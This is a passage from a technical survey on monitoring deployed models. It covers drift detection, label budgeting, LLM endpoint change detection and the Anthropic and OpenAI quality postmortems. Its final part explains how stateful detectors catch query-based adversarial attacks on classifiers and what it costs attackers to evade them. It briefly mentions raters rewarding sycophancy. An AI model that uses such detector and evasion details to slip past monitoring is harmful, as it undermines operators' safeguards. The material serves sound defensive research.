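Other methods test whether the model may no longer be reliable on the new inputs, without estimating its accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, introduced one called Detectron. It trains a second model to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it as much as possible on a batch of live inputs. The second model can hardly do both if the live inputs resemble the training data, but it can if they are unfamiliar, because the training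 data does not determine their answers.

Detectron trains up to five rival models in turn, each to disagree with the deployed model on the live inputs where all earlier rivals agreed with it. During training, agreeing with the deployed model on one more training example counts for more than disagreeing with it on the entire live batch. Detectron then measures the share of the batch on which any rival disagrees. To set the alarm threshold, the operator repeats the procedure 100 times on batches of normal data and takes the 95th percentile of that share. A variant instead compares the entropy of the combined predictions, which measures how undecided the deployed model and its rivals are as a group.

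Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that needs neither. The last layer of its model learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range and records the largest share of predictions in any one set that differ from the model's usual ones. It raises an alarm if that share is unusually large compared with batches of normal data.

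Both papers used three datasets on which the model's accuracy is known to drop: CIFAR-10.1 (a later re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test images), Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals) and heart disease records from several hospitals. The table shows the share of batches in which each test detected the change, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 | Heart disease, 10 / 50 |
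|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
| D3M | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% | 38% / 69% |

Detecting a change in tissue slides from ten images is impressive, but the comparison with Detectron favors D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures they use match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for 5%. They also left out Detectron's stronger entropy variant. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on heart disease with 50 patients.

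These three datasets show how often the tests detect harmful changes, but not how often they raise false alarms over harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron is very sensitive to distinctive features of the data, and that relying on it too much could prevent a model from being used where it would help people. They also assume covariate shift. Neither Detectron nor D3M would be expected to flag the gift-card fraud.

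### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

When labels arrive late but do arrive, the operator can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a model's average loss, called its risk, has risen by more than a tolerated amount. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. The rule is:

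raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment, ε is the tolerated increase, and L_t is a lower confidence bound on the live error rate after t labels. Suppose the classifier misclassified 10% of 1,000 labelled payments before release, and U is 12.5%. If ε is five percentage points, the alarm sounds once the operator can be confident that the live error rate is above 17.5%.

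The lower bound, like the guarantee of a conformal martingale, has to hold however often the operator checks it. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly recomputed an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate as data came in, more than 10% of simulated runs soon had a false alarm. With their bounds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any type of drift, even if the data keep drifting.

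One experiment tested whether altering handwritten digits would raise the error rate of a network trained on clean ones by ten percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible answers for each CIFAR-10 image, designed to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. Of three levels of fog added to the images, only the thickest consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerated five percentage points. A test for changes in the inputs might well have flagged all three levels.

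The method has weaknesses in practice. If disputes take six weeks to arrive, the evidence is delayed by six weeks. The labels also have to be representative of the traffic, but disputes are not, because they leave out blocked payments.

Another problem is that L_t reacts slowly to late changes, because when the data may keep drifting, it bounds the average error rate since monitoring began. If the error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 20%, the average will take another 300 days to reach 15%, even with unlimited labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. This detects late changes sooner, but weakens the guarantee in the same way as the CUSUM-style martingale. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average wait for one may be only 100 steps. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward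 confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in the error rate.

### How many labels it takes

The operator can also pay people to label some of the queries. For a random sample of n queries and a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 labels and 90% accuracy, this is 1.96 · √(0.09/400), or about 2.9 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 88% would therefore be consistent with a true accuracy that is still 90%.

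To test for a fall from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided 5% test that detects it 80% of the time, the operator needs about

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 1,500 labels. With only 400, the same test would detect the fall less than 40% of the time. A fall to 80% takes only about 70 labels, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. These figures assume the original 90% is known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a sample too, detecting the two-point fall takes about 3,000 labels from before the change and 3,000 from after it.

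Many services could afford 1,500 labels a month but not 1,500 a day. Some also have no one who can supply reliable answers. One participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained of a "lack of high-quality ground truth datasets for performance measurement" (ground truth means correct answers).

### Deciding when to ask an expert

An operator with a fixed labelling budget can spread it evenly over time or save it for moments when something looks wrong. Saving it all for alarms is dangerous because a test on the inputs may miss concept drift. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) proposes a compromise. Its policy scores how unusual the recent inputs are, ranks that score against all earlier scores, and requests labels more often when the rank is high, but never stops requesting them entirely. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some threshold, the policy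 also requests labels less often while the estimated accuracy is far from that threshold.

The theory behind MLDemon assumes that drift is gradual, with the distribution of inputs and labels changing by at most a small amount Δ from one query to the next. Without this limit, accuracy could collapse right after any label. Ginart and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, keeping the average error of the accuracy estimate below ε requires labelling a share of queries roughly proportional to Δ/ε³. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about eight times as many labels. They also prove that a policy that requests labels only after a detector flags a change in the inputs has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever detector it uses. MLDemon does about as well as labelling at regular intervals in the worst case, and better on average.

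The MLDemon paper compared its policy with regular and alarm-triggered labelling on eight data streams of 1,000 to 20,000 queries, including a real email inbox with spam, Australian weather records and photographs of faces in which masks became more common. MLDemon had the best trade-off between labels and error in 19 of 24 comparisons (eight streams with three measures of error each). When labels were scarce, it estimated accuracy with about 20% less error than the alarm-triggered policy did with the same number of labels. The alarm-triggered policy usually beat regular labelling, but sometimes did much worse.

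However, MLDemon estimated accuracy from only the 15 most recent labels. At 90% accuracy, an estimate from 15 labels has a margin of error of about 15 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but detecting a two-point fall would still take the 1,500 labels calculated above. The study also assumed that experts answer immediately and never make mistakes.

If an operator picks queries for labelling because they look strange or because the model is unsure of them, the model will probably do worse on them than on ordinary queries, and its accuracy on them will understate its overall accuracy. The operator can correct for this by recording each query's probability of being selected and giving less weight to queries that were more likely to be selected.

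### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

Another way to cut labeling costs is to have a second model, such as a language model acting as a judge, produce most of the labels. These labels contain mistakes, which may all be in the same direction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such labels without assuming they are correct. The operator collects automatic labels for many queries and human labels for a small random sample, then uses the sample to measure how far off the automatic labels are.

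Let h be 1 if a human judges the deployed model's answer correct and 0 if not, and let a be the automatic verdict on the same answer. The estimate of accuracy is

λ · (average of a over the unlabelled queries) + (average of h − λ · a over the human-labelled queries)

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the automatic labels. With λ = 0, the estimate does not use them. Suppose λ = 1 and accuracy is 94% on 20,000 queries according to the automatic labels. On another 400 queries, accuracy is 93% according to the automatic labels but 89% according to humans. The automatic labels therefore overestimate accuracy by four points, and the corrected estimate is 94 − 4 = 90%.

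*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the automatic labels are biased, because the bias appears in both parts of the formula and cancels. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is also at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

The operator gains more when the two kinds of label agree more often. If they disagree on 24 of the 400 queries in the example, the margin of error shrinks from 3.1 points with human labels alone to 2.4, the same reduction as adding about 260 human labels. If they disagree on 40, the gain disappears at λ = 1, and a smaller λ would be better. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such studies.

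*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with the error tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas. In each round, the monitor receives a few true labels and many automatic ones, and it uses only past rounds to choose the weight. The limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm holds however bad the automatic labels are. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that use no labels, whose guarantees depend on assumptions about calibration that are difficult to check. They report that their method monitored faster and more accurately than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

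The correction requires someone to supply true labels for a random sample of queries in every round. If the labels arrive three months late, the correction reflects mistakes from three months ago, and if a label never arrives, that query can't be used in the correction.

### Medicine, where outcomes arrive late

When a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days, no one can check its answer for three months. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Clinicians who do check a model's performance often do so by hand and at irregular intervals.

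Dolin and colleagues propose replacing such checks with formal tests. The hospital would first test whether its patients, or the relation between patients and outcomes, had changed. If so, it would test whether performance had fallen by more than a clinically meaningful margin. It could also test performance against a fixed minimum. The first test needs labels too. If it covered only patients' characteristics, it would miss pure concept drift, where only the relation between patients and outcomes changes, and the hospital would never go on to test performance.

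Hospitals can shorten the wait for labels by using surrogates, which are measurements that are available sooner and tend to correlate with the true outcome. Examples include billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. But the relation between a surrogate and the outcome can also drift. If a hospital changes how it codes a diagnosis, the model may seem to get worse even though only the coding has changed. Even the true outcome can make a correct prediction look wrong. If doctors respond to a correct warning with extra care and the patient recovers, the records will show a false alarm.

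Average accuracy can hide harm to a particular group of patients. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for a group that makes up a tenth of all patients. Overall accuracy falls by only two points, which takes about 1,500 labels to detect reliably, while about 25 labels from the group itself would be enough to detect its 20-point drop. But it is hard to know which group to check, and testing many groups again raises the risk of false alarms. Dolin and colleagues list the search for affected groups as an open problem in their position paper, which reports no trial of the proposed system.

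Nguyen and colleagues offer some evidence from hospital records. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran D3M on each later half-year. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with other age groups. Performance fell clearly as the share of other ages grew, and every method they tried detected this, including ordinary input tests. So D3M's advantage in these records was avoiding needless alarms. It could save only a little time here, since the hospital can count the actual deaths two weeks later. Counting would also reveal concept drift, such as a new treatment that saves patients whose records look like those of earlier patients who died.

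## Noticing that a language model service has got worse

A company that sells access to a language model has no measure of quality as definite as a hospital's count of deaths. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two good summaries of a contract that have almost no sentences in common. A different answer is therefore not evidence of a worse one. Individual bad answers are also easy to overlook. A programmer who gets clumsy code, for example, will often just ask again.

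If the service does seem worse, the provider may have changed the model itself, for example by training it further. The cause may also be the software and hardware that run the model. A provider can save money through quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Or users may now be bringing harder tasks and longer conversations to the same service.

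### The same questions on a schedule

An operator can rule out a change in users' behavior as the cause by sending a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals and scoring the answers the same way each time. *ChatLog* (2023) did this for ChatGPT, daily and monthly, with questions from 21 language benchmarks. According to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), most of the shifts *ChatLog* found were below 5%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found much larger shifts in their own study.

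Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the test that made the news, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took this as confirmation.

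Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisors to try, it answered without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor saw evidence of a change in the model's behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt, but not in its capability, which is what it can do.

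Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure supports the objection, since a model that calls nearly everything composite will be right about half the time. The March figure fits the objection less well, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test for primes. If the old result for primes still holds, the March version must also have recognised about 70% of the composites. But more than half of the composites in the range they used (1,000 to 20,000) are even, and a model can recognise those from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors.

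The way GPT-4 followed instructions clearly changed. The prompt told it to think step by step, yet its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Another task, also added later, was to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval (numbers that eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of their squared digits). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and again the June version mostly skipped the working. A model that skips the working will do badly on this task whether or not it could have done the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that none of this shows a lost ability. They also point out that this is little comfort to a developer whose software depended on the old behaviour.

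The scoring rule can also mislead. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the original study checked only whether GPT-4's output would run unedited. The June version added explanatory text around the code, so its output failed the check even when the code was correct.

In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor list three general problems with evaluating language models. A score may depend on the wording of the prompt, the test may not measure the ability it is named after, and the questions may have leaked into the training data. Leaks become more likely over time for scheduled tests, because an operator who sends the same questions through another company's API every day also puts them in that company's logs.

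### Comparing outputs without scoring them

An operator can also skip the scoring and test whether the answers still come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) call this *Model Equality Testing*. Let π(x) be the probability of choosing test prompt x, P(y | x) the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service gives it. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is:

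π(x) · P(y | x) = π(x) · Q(y | x) for every x and y

The reference can be the published parameters (or weights) of an open model, or the same service a month earlier.

The test measures the distance between the two sets of answers with MMD, so it needs a kernel that works on text. For two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

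Here 1{…} is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. If each word is one token, "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat lay on the mat" match at five of six positions. The kernel is crude, since one extra word at the start would shift every later token out of alignment. But it works with few samples, whereas a test that looks for identical answers may not find a single matching pair among a few hundred long answers.

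In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave each model 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 answers to each prompt, with at most 50 tokens per answer. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized models and watermarked ones (watermarking skews the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text). It detected the mildest quantization, to 16-bit numbers, much less often. It also detected further training on 1,000 examples of code more than half the time, although the prompts came from Wikipedia.

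They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The rules were lenient. The test accepted both full-precision and 16-bit versions, and an endpoint failed only if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected it at the 1% level. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity failed most often. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the Llama weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that Together learned of the work only when it became public.

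A failed test does not necessarily mean that the answers are worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that a pass does not certify faithful service either, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

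An audit that is cheap to run once can be expensive to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly Model Equality Testing would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values vary even between identical requests, partly because servers process many customers' requests together, so the method averages several requests and applies a permutation test. On 290 altered copies of five small open models, it scored the altered model higher than the original in about 92% of comparisons, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing.

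They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. Among the six providers with the most frequent changes, they found slightly more than one suspected change per endpoint per year. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, return the probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the model gives the tokens scores z₁ and z₂, the odds between them are

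p₁ / p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂) / τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the scores are tied and a tiny change in the model raises the first by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token now appears 50.25% of the time, and it would take around 250,000 queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds are about 22,000 to one and the second token practically disappears, so a handful of queries is enough. A prompt with one clear winner would reveal nothing at that temperature.

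The method finds near-ties by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only the output text, and a customer can run them without the provider's help. But both methods are so sensitive that a harmless server upgrade may set them off, so an alarm is mainly a reason to run a proper quality test.

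### Another model as the judge

Fixed prompts leave out most of what customers ask. To cover live use, an operator can draw a random sample of conversations each day, use another model to score each answer given the prompt and a scoring guide, and track the average.

Model judges have known biases. They tend to prefer longer answers, answers that resemble their own and, when comparing two answers, the one in a particular position, often the first. A constant bias does little harm when the operator only compares this week's scores with last week's, but it can mislead the operator when the service changes in a way that triggers it. If a provider makes answers shorter, for example, the average score may fall even if users prefer the shorter answers.

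A change in the mix of conversations can also lower the approval rate. Suppose the judge approves 95% of answers to simple questions and 75% of answers to coding questions. If coding grows from 20% to 40% of conversations, overall approval falls from 91% to 87%, although the service is no worse at either. Comparing scores within each type of task avoids this, as long as the tasks within a type don't get harder.

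The judge can also change. If it runs behind another company's API, it may be updated without notice, like the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked. As a precaution, operators can keep a few hundred old conversations and have the judge score them again every week. The conversations stay the same, so a shift in their average score beyond the usual noise must come from the judge. Running a judge from downloaded weights removes most of this risk. A small sample of human labels can correct the judge's remaining errors, as in the previous section, but Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

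### Ratings and complaints

Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but those who do may not be typical. Raters may also reward flattery, a problem in the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of 2025. Written complaints contain more detail but are harder to count. Complaints can also increase while the service stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for the complaints of 2023, that people notice more of a model's limitations the more they use it.

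Still, complaints prompted all three provider investigations below, before the companies' own tests had found the problem. Complaints can also supply new test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on how often the model makes things up in cases that users flagged.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

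| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Three models, for four to nine days; no share given |
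| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models; no share given |

The routing error got worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose conversation started on the wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many people, because at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 100 independent requests has a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted.

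The history of the compiler bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally lost the most probable token because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The second bug depended on conditions such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

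Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and trial releases to small groups. It says that the evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The early phase would have been hard to detect. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the wrong server cuts accuracy on test questions from 90% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy falls by only 0.24 points, and by the formula in the previous section, detecting that reliably takes about 97,000 test answers. With 16% affected, accuracy falls by 4.8 points and about 270 answers are enough. So a modest daily test could have caught the fault at its worst, but only if the test prompts had passed through the same routing as customers' requests.

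Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

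Anthropic fixed the routing and rolled back the other two changes in the first half of September, though the routing fix was still being rolled out to one outside platform, Amazon Bedrock, when the postmortem was published. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. Anthropic also says in the postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders largely have to trust this claim, although regular statistical comparisons could show whether outputs change at busy times.

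### When there is no single fault

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, a few weeks later. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team report no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Answers also got worse when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which it did in more sessions over time. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, which made their setups more complex.

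Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown an immediate problem. A better feedback command helped most, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers use.

Anthropic had to learn much the same lesson in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, blames three product changes:

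- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later.

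Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the word limit. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The deletion bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported.

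None of the three changes affected the API, because the faults were in the product built around the model. A customer who sent test prompts to the API every hour would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

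## Detecting attempts to fool a model

In an evasion attack, somebody searches for an input that makes a service fail even though it is working as intended. The faults at Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, made a service worse for its ordinary users. An operator can try to detect the search, which often takes thousands of queries, or judge the content of each query and answer. Research on image classifiers has concentrated on detecting the search, while companies that run language models rely more on judging content.

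### Why the search leaves a trail

An image classifier computes a score for each class from the values of the pixels. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate how a small change to each value would change a score, and can therefore prepare a misleading image without sending the service a single query. An outsider has to estimate these effects from the service's answers. For one pixel value x and a score f, the estimate is

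effect ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

The change h has to be small because the effect may be quite different further away, so the two queries are almost identical. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and their effects shift as the image changes, so the attacker has to keep estimating them. Practical attacks save queries by changing many values at once, but they still tend to need hundreds or thousands, and usually more if the service returns only a label instead of a score.

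Attack queries also stay close together because the finished image must still look like the original to a person. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet photographs were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than two photographs picked at random.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this observation. It works as follows:

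1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns each query into an embedding of 256 numbers. The service stores the recent embeddings for each account.
2. For a new query x, the detector finds the 50 nearest stored embeddings from the same account and averages their distances: d(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
4. The service closes the account and clears its stored queries.

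The encoder is needed because pixel values are a poor measure of similarity. Shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values, although it looks the same. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images. For two versions of one image, with embeddings e and e′, the training penalty is ‖e − e′‖², which pulls the embeddings together. For two different images, it is max(0, m² − ‖e − e′‖²), which pushes the embeddings apart until the distance between them is at least m. Embeddings also take less storage than images, and the company doesn't have to keep its customers' pictures.

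The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the gain levelled off at about 50 neighbours, and using more would delay the earliest possible alarm.

In experiments, two standard attacks eventually fooled the classifier every time. One needed about 14,700 queries per image and set off 288 alarms, while the other needed about 325,000 and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, the maximum rate if the detector has to collect 50 new queries after each alarm. An attacker who loses an account with each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one image that fools the classifier.

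The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own detector still set off 97 alarms. They estimated that avoiding detection altogether would raise the query fees for a single image from about $20 to about $1,500. So the defence mainly makes attacks more expensive, and it loses much of its value if attackers can get accounts cheaply.

#### Fingerprints shared across accounts

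Blacklight compares each query with stored queries from all accounts, so opening a new account does not give the attacker a clean start. Comparing whole images would be far too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others on an ordinary server. Blacklight instead gives each image a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values to a few levels, so that tiny changes disappear.
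2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 consecutive values. A small colour image with 3,072 values yields 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Hash each run, which means turning it into a number from which nobody can work back to the run. A secret ingredient in the calculation stops outsiders from predicting the numbers.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

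Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces fewer than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. Two unrelated images rarely share any of these numbers. Looking up a fingerprint takes a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four sets of images: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded. Blacklight also rejects each query it flags, and when it did so, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the detector of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of attack queries, as expected from a detector that raises one alarm per 51 queries. When the service rejected the flagged queries but left the accounts open, 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

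*AdvQDet*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), returns to embeddings but also searches the queries of all accounts. It adjusts CLIP, a large image encoder trained on captioned pictures, to give similar embeddings to ordinary variations of the same photograph, such as crops, and to versions that an attack has altered to look different to the encoder. If a new query closely matches a stored one, the service repeats its earlier answer. The attacker learns nothing new, and an honest customer who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer that is probably right.

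| Detector | Compares a query with | Tested on | Queries before the first alarm | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 50 nearest queries from the same account | 1 image set, 2 standard attacks | About 51 | 0.1%, by choice of threshold |
| Blacklight | Fingerprints from all accounts | 4 image sets, 5 attacks | 2 to 7 for four attacks, 19 to 48 for the slowest | Under 0.1% |
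| AdvQDet | Embeddings from all accounts | 5 image sets, 7 attacks | 2.7 on average | Not measured |

AdvQDet caught 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. In the same tests, Blacklight caught only half within five and needed 27 queries on average, mostly because it was slow to detect one type of attack on large images. Blacklight still held the attacks' average success rate to 1%, so its slower detection mattered less than it might seem. Without a false positive rate for AdvQDet, it is hard to tell how much of its speed comes from a better encoder and how much from a looser threshold.

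#### How far to trust the false positive rates

The low false positive rates were measured on research collections in which nearly every picture shows something different. Real customers upload the same photograph twice, or ten pictures taken a second apart, and a similarity detector would probably flag many of these. The problem would be worse for the fraud classifier, where near-identical queries are normal. Two honest payments for the same €9.99 subscription may differ only in the card and the time.

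False positives also become more likely as the store grows. Suppose two unrelated images match by accident once in ten million comparisons. A new image then has a 0.1% chance of matching something in a store of 10,000, but almost a 10% chance in a store of a million. The largest test set that Li and colleagues used to measure false positives had 50,000 images. They suggest emptying the store every day or two, which limits accidental matches but means that the detector can compare a new image only with those received since the store was last emptied.

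### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A looser threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more harmless ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) examines what determines how bad this trade-off is.

Let H(x) be the features that a detector extracts from an input x. The detector flags x if H(x) lies within a distance τ of the features of a stored query. Hooda and colleagues assume that the features roughly preserve distances, so that for any two inputs x and x′

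K_L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖H(x) − H(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − x′‖

The attacker takes an input and adds random noise δ with standard deviation β to each of its values. Let M be the average distance between two harmless inputs, and α the probability that the detector mistakes two harmless inputs for a match. The theorem states that

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α) )

The proof has two parts. If the detector flags the noisy input, the input's features have moved by at most τ, so the noise has length at most τ / K_L. A large τ therefore helps detection, but a limit on false alarms also limits τ. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average M exceeds a value t with probability at most M/t. Applying this to the distance between harmless inputs gives τ ≤ K_U · M / (1 − α), and combining the two bounds gives the theorem.

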